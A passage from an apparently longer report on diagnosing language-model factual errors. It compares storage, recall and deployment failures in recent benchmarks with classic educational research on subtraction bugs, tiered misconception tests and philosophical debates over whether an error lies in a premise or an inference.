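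Each fact has ten questions. One fact is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. In the two storage tasks, the passage stops at the words "along with bassist". The four knowledge questions come without the passage. Two are *direct* and ask for the bassist, and two are *reverse* and ask for the band. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions.

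Every model answered every question eight times with reasoning and eight times without, which produced about 4.5 million responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them. Its grades matched those of a GPT-5-based grader on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 responses.

A fact then falls into one of five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each for four of the models.

| Profile | Stored | Known without reasoning | Known with reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B |
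|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Either | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Calderon and colleagues reserve the term "recall failure" for facts that the model can't produce even with reasoning. This report uses a broader definition that also covers facts the model recalls only with reasoning.

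Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, and GPT-5.2 had stored 92%. But without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro failed the knowledge test on 26% of all facts despite having stored them, and GPT-5 on 34%. Larger models mostly store more facts. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, but the share of facts stored but not known without reasoning rose to 40%.

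Rare facts were particularly hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones without reasoning but only 63.3% of the rare ones. When the strongest models on this benchmark fail on an obscure fact, they have usually stored it but failed to recall it.

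With reasoning, models trained to reason could produce 40 to 65% of the stored facts that they had failed to recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts that they had not stored. This is surprising because a fact such as a bassist's name doesn't normally follow from other facts. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. Reasoning might make answers more varied, so one is more likely to be right by luck. The model might work out the answer from other facts. Or reasoning might bring up related material that helps the model recall the stored fact, much as people try to remember someone's name by going over what they know about that person.

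The first explanation fails for models trained to reason, because their answers became more consistently right, and variety would have made them less consistent. It may hold for the Gemma models, which reasoned only because the prompt told them to and became less consistent. The researchers favor recall over inference as the explanation because each fact is a single statement that needs no derivation, but they can't exclude inference. In their example, a model might reason that Oasis came from Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club, and that new bands often played there, and so reach the right venue for the band's first gig by an educated guess. Models that have stored the target fact have probably stored more of the related facts too, so reasoning should help more with stored facts whether it works by recall or inference.

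### How much depends on the definitions

One pass in two tasks is enough for a fact to count as stored, whereas a known fact needs four passes in four questions. Imagine a model with no special difficulty in recalling facts, which has a 90% chance of passing each of the six, independently of the others. Its results would be:

stored = 1 − 0.1² = 99%

known = 0.9⁴ = 66%

About a third of all facts would look like recall failures, which is close to the real results for GPT-5. The example exaggerates the effect, because a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others. Even so, the gap between 95% stored and 62% known does not directly measure how badly GPT-5 recalls facts.

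GPT-5 passed all four questions for about 65% of the facts it had stored. It passed both direct questions for 82.9% of them and both reverse questions for 74%. Dropping the reverse questions would lower the share of stored facts counted as recall failures from about 35% to 17%.

Whether to drop them depends on what counts as knowing a fact. Most people would say someone knows the fact about Oasis and the Boardwalk even if they can recall it in only one direction. On the other hand, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. The models seem to have the link in both directions but can't always produce the answer when asked in reverse. The useful test for diagnosis asks in the same direction as the question the model got wrong.

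The remaining 17% is better evidence of recall failure, since the direct questions ask for the same name or date as the storage tasks. However, the storage tasks include about a hundred words of the original passage, which might help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. Gemma 3 1B, given the same passages, passed the storage test for only 14% of facts, so a weak model can't guess most answers from the passages, though a stronger one might infer more.

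The researchers also raised the pass mark for each question from more than half of the responses to as many as 99% of them. The leading models still appeared to have stored nearly all the facts, and recall failures caused a large share of the errors. The researchers did not vary the one-of-two and four-of-four rules in these checks. The test also relied on Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly include in training. A model that has stored 98% of these facts may have stored a far smaller share of the facts in a technical manual or a local newspaper.

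### A hint of one token

People who can't quite recall a word often get it when they hear its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (October 2026), Sok, Yeom and colleagues tried the equivalent on 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. They supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. They left out questions with single-token answers, because the hint would have been the whole answer.

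On three collections of English questions, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. For all but the three weakest models, the share was between 40 and 50%. It did not shrink with size, although larger models made fewer errors. A random first token lowered accuracy, so the benefit didn't come merely from starting the answer for the model.

A correct first token gives away information, however. A model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" may guess Paris without having learned anything about those games. Results in other languages suggest that this information matters. The first token of a Russian answer is often a single letter, and the hint helped relatively little in Russian, even though the models did fairly well on the Russian questions without it. Longer first tokens also helped more in English, though even one character helped somewhat.

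Sok and colleagues designed a control for this. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two about places, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's answer. They chose pairs in which the model had assigned the two tokens about equal probability, and used only questions where the correct first token was not among the model's leading candidates. If the hint acted only as information, the model should continue with equal confidence from either token.

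The four models tested changed their answers about as often after a wrong token as after the right one (78% and 74% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B). But all four continued more confidently from the right token in 60 to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. If a model either recognises the right token or guesses at random, these figures imply that it recognised the right token in between a fifth and a third of cases. These were hard cases, and recognition may be more common where the right token was already among the model's candidates. Even so, the control is consistent with a good deal of guessing, so the share of errors that the hint corrects is better read as an upper limit on recall failures of this kind.

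As a second piece of evidence, the researchers had two of the models reason about each question 16 times and counted the fact as stored if any of the answers was right. By that standard, Llama 3.1 8B had stored 77% of the answers that the hint recovered, and the 70B version 62%. Sok and colleagues attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues, whose test for storage was stricter because it allowed no reasoning and required more than one right answer. One right answer in 16 attempts could be a lucky guess or a conclusion drawn from other facts, so these percentages probably overstate how much the models had stored.

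The hint can't improve a model in use, because someone has to know the answer to give it. When the researchers let Llama 3.1 8B choose among 36 possible first characters, the resulting answers included a correct one for two-thirds of the questions, but the model usually chose its original wrong start. A person diagnosing an error normally knows the right answer, so they could use the hint as one quick check for a recall failure.

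### Facts that a model states but does not use

Deployment failures require a different test, because the model can produce the fact on request. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) introduces one called Scientist QA, along with a companion test about everyday choices, Real-Life Constrained QA. To build Scientist QA, the researchers took the Wikipedia profiles of 9,090 scientists and found the pairs with the most similar careers. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fitted both scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out.

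One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. Einstein won the prize, so the answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers asked whether Einstein won the prize and whether Witten did. These are *single-fact questions*, each of which tests one fact needed to answer the main question.

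There are 2,925 main questions, each with its own pair of single-fact questions. Four models answered them without web access, at a lower and a higher level of reasoning. The researchers also tested the models on a version of the main question that included both scientists' profiles.

| Model | Reasoning | Errors with names only | Error rate when both single facts were right | Error rate when at least one was wrong | Share of errors with both single facts right | Errors with profiles supplied |
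|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Lower | 699 | 18.99% | 39.74% | 60.66% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Higher | 182 | 2.62% | 28.86% | 36.26% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Lower | 1,089 | 34.46% | 41.30% | 55.10% | 99 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Higher | 309 | 6.04% | 27.89% | 45.31% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Lower | 73 | 2.01% | 19.05% | 78.08% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Higher | 92 | 2.59% | 27.27% | 80.43% | 0 |
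| GPT-5.2 | Lower | 344 | 7.91% | 34.52% | 57.56% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Higher | 300 | 6.25% | 37.20% | 53.00% | 0 |

Missing knowledge matters, since every model made more errors when it had got a single-fact question wrong, but it doesn't account for every error. With less reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 699 errors, and it had answered both single-fact questions correctly for 424 of them (60.66%). Gemini's share was higher, though it made few errors in total, perhaps partly because it had written the questions.

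Claude's results seem to point in opposite directions. If it had both facts and still chose the wrong scientist, its inference was apparently at fault. Yet its errors fell from 699 to 5 when the researchers supplied the profiles, which contain facts but no reasoning. This suggests that Claude had lacked knowledge. At least 419 of the errors that disappeared were among the 424 where Claude had answered the single-fact questions correctly, so the profiles helped with more than the other 275, where it had missed one.

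Deployment failures would explain both results. The single-fact questions suggest that Claude could produce each fact when asked for it alone. The profiles show that Claude could compare two scientists correctly when given the facts. It failed when it had to retrieve the facts and compare the scientists in the same answer. Hu and colleagues interpret their results similarly, saying that the test is mainly about retrieving and applying the decisive fact.

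They also call the problem "inference misalignment", which makes it sound like an inference error, but whether it is one depends on what the model retrieved. Claude made an inference error if it retrieved Einstein's Nobel Prize and chose Einstein anyway, but if it never retrieved the prize, its choice may have been reasonable given the facts it did retrieve. The prompt asked only for a name, so the answers don't show which happened.

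Guessing is another reason to doubt the 60.66% figure. The single-fact questions are yes-or-no, so a model that guessed both answers would get both right a quarter of the time. With less reasoning, Claude got both right for 76.34% of the pairs. Suppose that it guessed at random whenever it didn't know a fact, and that knowing one fact in a pair made it no more likely to know the other. It would then have known each fact about 75% of the time and both facts about 56% of the time. That leaves about 20% of all pairs, or 600, in which Claude got both answers right with at least one lucky guess. If it then chose the wrong scientist in half of those pairs, guessing would explain about 300 of the 424 errors.

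That calculation is deliberately harsh, since a model with partial knowledge does better than a coin flip. It still leaves more than 100 errors that guessing doesn't explain. But the share of real deployment failures could be well below 60%. Hu and colleagues could have narrowed it down by asking each single-fact question in several ways, as Calderon and colleagues did.

More reasoning helped some models much more than others. Errors made despite having both single facts right fell from 424 to 66 for Claude and from 600 to 140 for DeepSeek. For GPT-5.2 they fell only from 198 to 159, and for Gemini they rose from 57 to 74. Reasoning lets a model state each fact before it compares the scientists, which would explain the large improvements but not why GPT-5.2 gained so little.

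Hu and colleagues trace the errors to how often a model met certain associations in training. In their theory, an association that respects the decisive fact competes with a more familiar shortcut. Written in words, their main result says roughly that

odds of the shortcut answer ≥ (frequency of the shortcut ÷ frequency of the correct association) × (how reliably the shortcut leads to its answer ÷ how reliably the correct association leads to its own)

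The odds are the probability of the shortcut answer divided by that of the correct one. The researchers assume in their derivation that the wording of the question does not change these odds, which more or less guarantees that the more frequent association wins. They also could not measure the frequencies, because the companies keep their training data private.

The researchers checked whether models simply pick the more famous name, and found that they don't. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, yet every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. The researchers conclude that the shortcut must be a specific link, for example between a person and an award, which is possible but not something their experiment tests.

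The profiles list each scientist's occupations, fields, awards and education, which is more than the two facts Claude had already stated. To help settle what went wrong, a prompt could state only that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics and that Witten did not, then ask the main question. Any errors that remained would be inference errors or misreadings, since the prompt would supply the facts. Those that disappeared would have been deployment failures, or gaps in knowledge that a lucky guess had hidden.

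## The case for diagnosing from a pattern of wrong answers

Education researchers have long doubted that anyone can diagnose a mistake from a single wrong answer. They ask more questions instead. Different causes of an error can lead a pupil to different answers on other questions, so the answers to a well-chosen set can show which cause is responsible.

This research mainly distinguishes misconceptions from slips. A *misconception* is a false belief or faulty rule that repeatedly produces the same error. A *slip* is a random mistake that does not recur on questions of the same kind.

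### Bugs in subtraction

The best-known example is written subtraction. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described BUGGY, a program that represented subtraction as a network of small procedures, such as borrowing from the next column, and stored faulty versions of some of them. Replacing a correct procedure with a faulty one, or *bug*, produced a method that still ran but gave wrong answers. A later program, DEBUGGY, searched a library for the bug or combination of bugs that best reproduced a pupil's answers. VanLehn (1987), in *Student Modelling*, reports that the library held 104 bugs, which researchers found by going through several thousand tests by hand.

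In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) accepted a diagnosis only if the bug accounted for the answers on an entire test, down to the digits. A few random mistakes are very unlikely to meet that standard.

Suppose a pupil writes 63 − 29 = 46, when the right answer is 34. The pupil may be subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column, which gives 9 − 3 = 6 in the units and 6 − 2 = 4 in the tens. But a pupil who borrows without reducing the tens column, and who thinks that 13 − 9 is 6, also writes 46. A second question, 71 − 28, distinguishes the two because it requires borrowing but doesn't involve 13 − 9. The first pupil writes 57, while the second gets 11 − 8 right but still doesn't reduce the tens column, and writes 53.

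| Question | Right answer | Always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger | Borrows without reducing the tens, and takes 13 − 9 to be 6 | Copies the lower digit when the upper digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 − 29 | 34 | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| 71 − 28 | 43 | 57 | 53 | 43 |
| 50 − 23 | 27 | 33 | 37 | 33 |

The last column shows another common bug. A teacher who asked only 50 − 23 could not distinguish this bug from the habit of subtracting the smaller digit from the larger, since both give 33. Ten more questions in which the top number ends in zero would not help.

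Some explanations are also more likely than others from the start. Langley, Wogulis and Ohlsson (1989), in *Rules and Principles in Cognitive Diagnosis*, list the most common subtraction bugs with their relative frequencies. The frequency is 124 for subtracting the smaller digit from the larger and 22 for borrowing without reducing the next column. The first explanation of 46 is therefore more likely even before the second question, especially since the other also requires a mistake about 13 − 9.

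### How a gap in knowledge becomes a bug

A library of bugs doesn't explain why pupils have these bugs and not others. Brown and VanLehn proposed that a bug begins with a gap, a step the pupil has forgotten or never learned. The pupil follows the incomplete procedure until reaching an *impasse*, where the next step seems impossible, and then improvises a *repair* to carry on. The theory also includes *critics*, which reject repairs that would lead to an unreasonable-looking solution.

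Two pupils can lack the same piece of knowledge and still give different wrong answers. Suppose neither has learned to borrow from a zero, and both try 404 − 187, which is 217. They need to borrow for the units, but the next digit is 0. One pupil skips reducing that digit, carries on, and writes 227. The other borrows from the 4 instead, borrows from it again for the tens column, and writes 127.

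Brown and VanLehn judged the theory by whether it generated the bugs they had observed without generating methods so absurd that experts agreed no pupil would use them. They admitted that their account of the gaps was inadequate in places, but thought their account of the repairs held up. VanLehn reports that adding the theory's predictions to DEBUGGY's library gave a much better fit to some pupils' answers. That is stronger evidence than matching the bugs already in the library, because the theory had predicted faulty methods that analysis by hand had missed.

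### The pupils that the programs could not diagnose

Pupils sometimes start a test with one faulty method and finish with another, which VanLehn called *bug migration*. Repair theory suggests this happens because the pupil tries a different repair for the same gap in knowledge. An examiner who looked only for exact repetition might mistake these errors for slips and miss the gap.

A pupil may also have a bug that is not in the library. VanLehn warns that the program will then try to explain the answers with some combination of other bugs, and may get the diagnosis completely wrong. One solution is to build bugs from smaller parts. ACM, a program by Langley and Ohlsson, combines conditions with actions to form rules:

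number of possible rules ≈ actions × 2^conditions

With 5 actions and 10 conditions, there are about 5,120 possible rules. A program that considers all of them is more likely to include the right one, but more of its rules will fit any given set of answers, so it may need more questions to choose between them.

These programs left many pupils without a diagnosis, about 50% of the children analysed in Orey and Burton's *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (1992). (This is John Burton, not the co-author of BUGGY.) Orey and Burton also found that diagnoses from error patterns were unrelated to the results of a broader clinical assessment of what each child knew, and they judged the clinical approach more appropriate. The programs used only the children's final answers.

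Leaving a pupil undiagnosed may still be better than guessing. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) examines three language models that diagnosed pupils' difficulties from maths tutoring conversations. Human reviewers judged that the evidence supported no diagnosis in 21% of cases, but the models withheld a diagnosis in only 9 to 10%. They diagnosed conceptual gaps too often, for example when a pupil had correctly stated two division facts before the response broke off partway through a step.

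VanLehn's account also suggests that wrong answers from AI systems will be harder to diagnose than subtraction errors. In that account, diagnosis is hardest when the examiner sees only the final answer and the task depends on facts instead of a fixed procedure, because any of the facts the pupil might have used could be responsible. Both conditions apply when someone asks a factual question of a chatbot whose reasoning is hidden.

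### Asking for the reason and the confidence

Science teachers have developed tests that collect more than an answer. In *two-tier* tests, pupils choose an answer and then a reason for it. In *three-tier* tests, they also state whether they are sure, and in *four-tier* tests they do this separately for the answer and the reason. *A Review and Comparison of Diagnostic Instruments to Identify Students' Misconceptions* (Kaltakci Gurel, Eryılmaz and McDermott, 2015) covered 273 studies. Interviews were the most common method, at 53%, while 3% of the studies used three-tier tests and 1% used four-tier tests.

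The table below summarises their rules for interpreting the responses. The percentages come from *Using Three-Tier Diagnostic Test to Assess Students' Misconceptions of States of Matter* (Kirbulut and Geban, 2014), in which 102 Turkish pupils aged 15 and 16 took a three-tier test about solids, liquids and gases.

| Answer | Reason | Sure? | Diagnosis | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes | Understanding | 42% |
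| Right | Wrong | Yes | False positive; rarely a misconception | 8.9% |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | False negative, put down to a slip | 3.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Yes | Misconception; rarely a slip | About 20% |
| Either | Either | No | Lack of knowledge | 25.2% |

The 42% comes from the pupils' average score of 7.96 out of 19, and the 20% is what remains after subtracting the other rows. In an earlier pilot with 195 pupils, false positives made up 10.7% of responses, false negatives 4.0% and lack of knowledge 38.8%.

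"False positive" and "false negative" here describe the mistakes a teacher would make by looking only at the answers. The figures don't measure how often the three-tier diagnosis is itself wrong, which would require an independent check such as an interview. They still support asking for reasons, because about one in six of the confident wrong answers came with the right reason.

The averages also hide large differences between questions. One question asked what happens to a balloon attached to a flask of air when the flask cools from 40 °C to 5 °C. In the pilot, 41% of pupils confidently and correctly answered that the balloon shrinks, but chose a wrong reason. One of the wrong reasons was that the particles of air shrink.

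Another pilot question had a false-negative rate of 24.1%. Many pupils chose the right reason why water droplets form on a cold bottle, but said that hot air, rather than water vapour in the air, condenses there. Kirbulut and Geban suggest the pupils were careless. The pupils may also have misread the options, and the test has no separate category for that. Newman's interview, which starts by having the pupil read the question aloud, can check for misreading.

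Adding tiers lowered the measured rate of all 20 misconceptions in the pilot. The rate for the most common one fell from 83% based on answers alone to 31% when reasons were added and 24% when confidence was added as well. The drop shows how much a diagnosis can depend on the amount of evidence collected. It doesn't prove that the final figure is right, because each tier adds a condition that a response must meet, so the rates could not have risen.

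Offering a list of reasons creates its own problems. Kaltakci Gurel and colleagues describe a study in which six college students thought aloud while taking a two-tier test on photosynthesis. The study raised doubts about whether the students' mistakes came from misconceptions or from the test's wording. Students can also pick a reason because it fits the answer they have just given, much as the model without reasoning fitted the riddle's lines to "sugar cube".

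The category "lack of knowledge" is also broad. A four-tier test has 16 possible combinations of answer, reason and the two confidence ratings, and 12 of them lead to that diagnosis. A pupil who gives the right answer for the right reason, but has some doubt about the reason, falls into the same category as one who guessed everything.

### Fragments instead of misconceptions

Some researchers doubt that pupils have stable misconceptions. Andrea diSessa argued in the early 1990s that people's intuitive physics consists of many small ideas drawn from experience, called *phenomenological primitives*, and that the situation determines which ones a person uses. One such idea is that being closer to a source makes its effect stronger. This is true of a candle or a loudspeaker, but it can lead someone to say that summer is hot because the Earth is closer to the Sun.

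On this view, the pupil may have had no belief about the Earth's distance from the Sun in summer until the teacher asked. A three-tier test would still record a misconception if the pupil felt sure of the answer. John Smith, diSessa and Jeremy Roschelle added in *Misconceptions Reconceived* that the ideas behind such errors are often useful elsewhere, so teachers should help pupils refine them instead of trying to remove them.

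The subtraction research gives each side some support. The programs could diagnose about half of the children, which suggests that many pupils follow a faulty rule consistently, at least for the length of a test. Bug migration and the undiagnosed half fit the fragments view better. Schools also teach subtraction as an explicit procedure, so pupils may have more stable rules for it than for the seasons.

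If a pupil's error comes from fragments of knowledge, an examiner should ask which situations bring it out instead of which false belief the pupil has. The same may be true of language models, such as the one that accepted Slocum and colleagues' false law of gravity only in some settings.

### Skill profiles for language models

*Cognitive diagnosis* is the branch of this research that has spread furthest to AI. It is a set of statistical methods for working out which skills someone has from the questions they get right and wrong. Experts or software first list the skills each question needs. *From Scores to Skills* (2025) uses this approach to assess language models on finance.

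Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, applied it to 2,765 models and 903 difficult maths questions, using 28 skills. Their method allows for slips and lucky guesses:

chance of a right answer = 1 − slip rate, if the model has every skill the question needs

chance of a right answer = guess rate, if it lacks any of them

The average guess rate was 15%, but the average slip rate, which is how often models failed despite supposedly having all the necessary skills, was about half. Liu and colleagues point out that the questions were very hard, with an average score of only 26%. But these failures are too frequent to be slips in the ordinary sense. The 28 skills probably leave out much of what the questions require, and the formula counts the resulting failures as slips.

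Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *SkillEval* that well-chosen questions save effort. They analysed 3,811 models and 9,523 questions in several subjects, and had GPT-4o-mini name the skills each question needed. Human annotators accepted 83.6% of the assignments in a sample. To assess a new model, their program repeatedly chooses a question the model seems about equally likely to get right or wrong, favouring questions that test several skills. After 20 such questions, its predictions of the model's benchmark scores were off by 6.1 percentage points on average, about the same as after 100 random questions.

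However, both studies record only whether each answer was right. Answers of 57 and 53 to 71 − 28 would be scored the same, although which one a pupil writes reveals the method the pupil used. VanLehn distinguished diagnostic programs that can represent only missing knowledge from those that can also represent misconceptions. Skill profiles belong to the first group. They can show that a model is weak in biology, but not that it classifies whale sharks as mammals.

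### Errors that survive rephrasing

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models repeat the same error when a question is reworded. They took general-knowledge questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and wrote 30 paraphrases of each. Combining these with three instructions to give only an answer and five settings for word selection produced up to 450 versions of each question. They then repeated the analysis with a fourth instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

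The researchers call an error a *semantic illusion* if at least one version produces the right answer. If every version produces a wrong answer and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call it a *confabulation*. The table shows the results with ten paraphrases.

| Instructions | Right at least once | Always wrong, never uncertain | Never right, uncertain at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
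| Answer only, plus the invitation to say "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Most of the errors in the first column are probably recall failures, since the model can produce the right answer without outside information. Kim and colleagues checked whether the paraphrases gave the answer away and found that, on average, they made the right answer no more probable than the original question did.

But these errors recur more often than the label suggests. Among questions that a model got right at least once, the median share of paraphrases it answered correctly was only 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. An error can therefore count as one that vanishes even though the model repeats it on about five in six paraphrases. By the standards of research on pupils, that looks much more like a misconception than a slip.

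The labels also depend on how many paraphrases the researchers try. They recommend about ten, because the labels then agree well with those from all 30. Suppose, though, that a model has a 13% chance of answering each paraphrase correctly, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all ten wrong is:

0.87¹⁰ ≈ 25%

A quarter of such questions would appear to have persistent errors. With 30 paraphrases, about 1.5% would. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the number of persistent errors as an upper limit, since one more paraphrase might still produce the right answer.

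The fall from 36% to 4% suggests that few of the persistent errors were firm false beliefs. In most cases the model would express uncertainty if invited to, so it may have been guessing because it had not learned the fact. Such guesses and firm false beliefs are both knowledge errors, but only the false beliefs are misconceptions. The size of the fall may be misleading, however, because a single expression of uncertainty was enough to move a question out of the persistent group, even if the model answered every other version incorrectly.

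Repeated questioning suits language models better than pupils. Pupils get tired, remember earlier questions and may learn from the test, whereas an examiner can ask a model each question in a new conversation, at little cost. But paraphrases only test whether an error persists. A system might answer "yes" to ten versions of the whale shark question because it thinks whale sharks are mammals or because it always draws the same bad conclusion from "some fish". The examiner still needs the equivalent of 71 − 28, a question that the system would answer differently depending on the cause.

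The comparison with pupils is weakest on confidence. Nobody seems to have given language models a full three- or four-tier test, but Kim and colleagues asked models from several families for an answer with a confidence score from 0 to 100%. The models consistently gave high scores to wrong answers, and scores close to zero only when they declined to answer, so letting these models say "I don't know" reveals more than asking how sure they are. A three-tier test could classify many of their guesses as misconceptions, along with the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found on questions whose answers the models knew.

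## The case that one error fits several diagnoses

The sceptical view is that some wrong answers have no single correct diagnosis. Checking each premise and step works only if an argument has a fixed list of premises, but people and AI systems leave much of their reasoning unstated. Whoever diagnoses the error has to fill in the rest, and can often choose whether the completed argument has a false premise or an invalid step.

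### Moving an error from the step to the premises

Take any invalid step from a premise P to a conclusion C, and add the unstated premise "if P, then C". The step becomes valid, because C follows from P together with "if P, then C". For the whale shark, the expanded argument is:

- Whale sharks are fish, and some fish are warm-blooded.
- If whale sharks are fish and some fish are warm-blooded, then whale sharks are warm-blooded.
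- Therefore, whale sharks are warm-blooded.

The added premise is false because its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. Such a premise is false whenever true premises lead to a false conclusion, so a sceptic can redescribe every such inference error as a knowledge error.

A knowledge error can also look like an inference error when the false belief is left unstated. The system that concluded whale sharks are warm-blooded relied on the false belief that they are mammals and the true belief that mammals are warm-blooded. If its answer had included only the true belief, an examiner would see a conclusion about whale sharks that doesn't follow from the stated premise.

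Gaps like these are normal in arguments. Hitchcock reports in *The Problem of Missing Premisses* that the conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in only 6% of arguments sampled from scholarly books and 7.7% of those sampled from radio phone-ins. Aristotle noticed such gaps in speeches, and thought that speakers leave out what their listeners can supply. In his example, a speaker who wants to show that Doreius has won a contest with a crown as its prize only has to say that he won at the Olympics, because everybody knows that Olympic winners receive crowns.

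Hitchcock also explains why the missing premise is hard to identify. He joins the premises and the conclusion into one "if … then" sentence, then replaces the terms that occur more than once with variables. But an examiner can choose which of those terms to replace. Replacing only "whale sharks" gives "if x is a fish and some fish are warm-blooded, then x is warm-blooded", which is a mistake about fish. Replacing "fish" and "warm-blooded" as well gives "if x is an F and some Fs are G, then x is G", which is a mistake about groups in general. Two examiners could therefore agree that the system has a false belief and still disagree about which one.

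### Reading people charitably

In *On the relation between logic and thinking* (1962), the psychologist Mary Henle argued that people who seem to reason badly have often changed, dropped or added a premise, or have not accepted the task. Their reasoning may be valid for the premises they actually used.

The whale shark can illustrate all four possibilities. A person who hears "some fish are warm-blooded" as "fish are warm-blooded" has changed a premise, and one who assumes that whale sharks are among the warm-blooded fish has added one. Someone who is told that whale sharks are fish and that all fish have gills, but forgets the first statement, may deny that whale sharks must have gills. Finally, a person may be asked whether "whale sharks are warm-blooded" follows from "whale sharks are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded". If they say no because whale sharks are really fish, they have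 answered a question about biology instead of logic.

Logicians use "some" to mean "at least one, and possibly all", but in conversation it often suggests "but not all". A person who infers from "some fish are warm-blooded" that some fish are not has made a mistake by the logicians' standard, but has reasoned correctly from the sentence as they understood it. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* mentions researchers who similarly attribute some wrong answers in reasoning experiments to an inaccurate understanding of the problem.

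The philosophers Willard Van Orman Quine and Donald Davidson gave a more general reason for such charity. An interpreter can't work out what a speaker's sentences mean without assuming something about what the speaker believes, and can't work out the beliefs without knowing what the sentences mean. Under the *principle of charity*, the interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent. On this view, an interpreter attributes meaning, belief and rationality together. If a system argues from "some fish" to whale sharks, that single answer is compatible with an odd use of "some", with a false belief about whale sharks, and with bad reasoning.

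Stich's *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985) describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett as holding that attributing beliefs to a person, an animal or an artefact presupposes that it is fully rational. If that is right, an examiner can never say that a system has certain beliefs and systematically draws bad conclusions from them, which would push every diagnosis towards knowledge error. Dennett's view is a stronger form of the interpretationism that Smolin and Wilder tested on language models.

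Stich objects that we attribute beliefs to irrational people all the time, and gives the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task as an example. People saw four cards, each with one half covered, and had to say which halves they needed to uncover to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. The answer is the card showing a circle on the left and the card showing no circle on the right. Only five of 128 students got it right. Most of the others chose just the card showing a circle on the left, or that card and the one showing a circle on the right.

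Misreading the rule as working in both directions doesn't explain the students' answers. If they had thought that a circle on the right also required one on the left, they would have needed to see all four cards. Their reaction to the solution is even harder to explain as a misreading. When the experimenters uncovered the card with no circle on the right, it had a circle on the left. Many people agreed that this card made the rule false, yet insisted that they had not needed to see it. Stich concludes that they understood the problem and had no false beliefs about what the experimenters were asking.

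In Stich's own account, attributing beliefs to someone presupposes only that they resemble us in relevant ways. We can describe a person as believing one thing and wrongly inferring another if we can imagine making that mistake ourselves. This account allows for inference errors, but it is less helpful for AI systems, which sometimes make mistakes no person would.

The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defended human rationality in another way, in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981). As Stich presents the argument, our only source for the rules of good reasoning is people's intuitions about which particular inferences are right, so a theory of how people *ought* to reason is an idealised summary of those intuitions. A psychological theory of people's underlying ability to reason summarises the same intuitions in the same way. The two theories must therefore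 match, and no experiment could show that the underlying ability is faulty.

Cohen's conclusion is weaker than Dennett's. He accepts that people draw bad conclusions, much as fluent speakers make grammatical mistakes when they are tired or distracted. He denies only that these mistakes reveal a faulty ability to reason. An examiner could accept this and still diagnose an inference error. Stich replies that people may differ in their underlying abilities, in which case Cohen cannot say whose intuitions set the standard. Cohen's argument also has little force for AI systems, because if human intuitions set the standard for good reasoning, a language model's ability may not match it.

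### Incomplete premises in legal reasoning

*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) uses something close to the sceptic's construction to classify errors by language models. The study used 175 multiple-choice questions about American civil procedure. To develop the categories, human reviewers examined 120 worked answers, containing about 537 steps in total, from Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

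The categories separate errors in the premises from errors in the conclusion. They cover wrong conclusions drawn from false or incomplete premises, but not wrong conclusions drawn from correct and complete ones. Mishra and colleagues argue that this last kind is "essentially" a conclusion from incomplete premises, because either the premises were insufficient or the model failed to write down a key one. They also count the incorrect application of a legal rule as an error in the premises. The categories therefore treat much of what other researchers would call bad reasoning as a fault in the premises.

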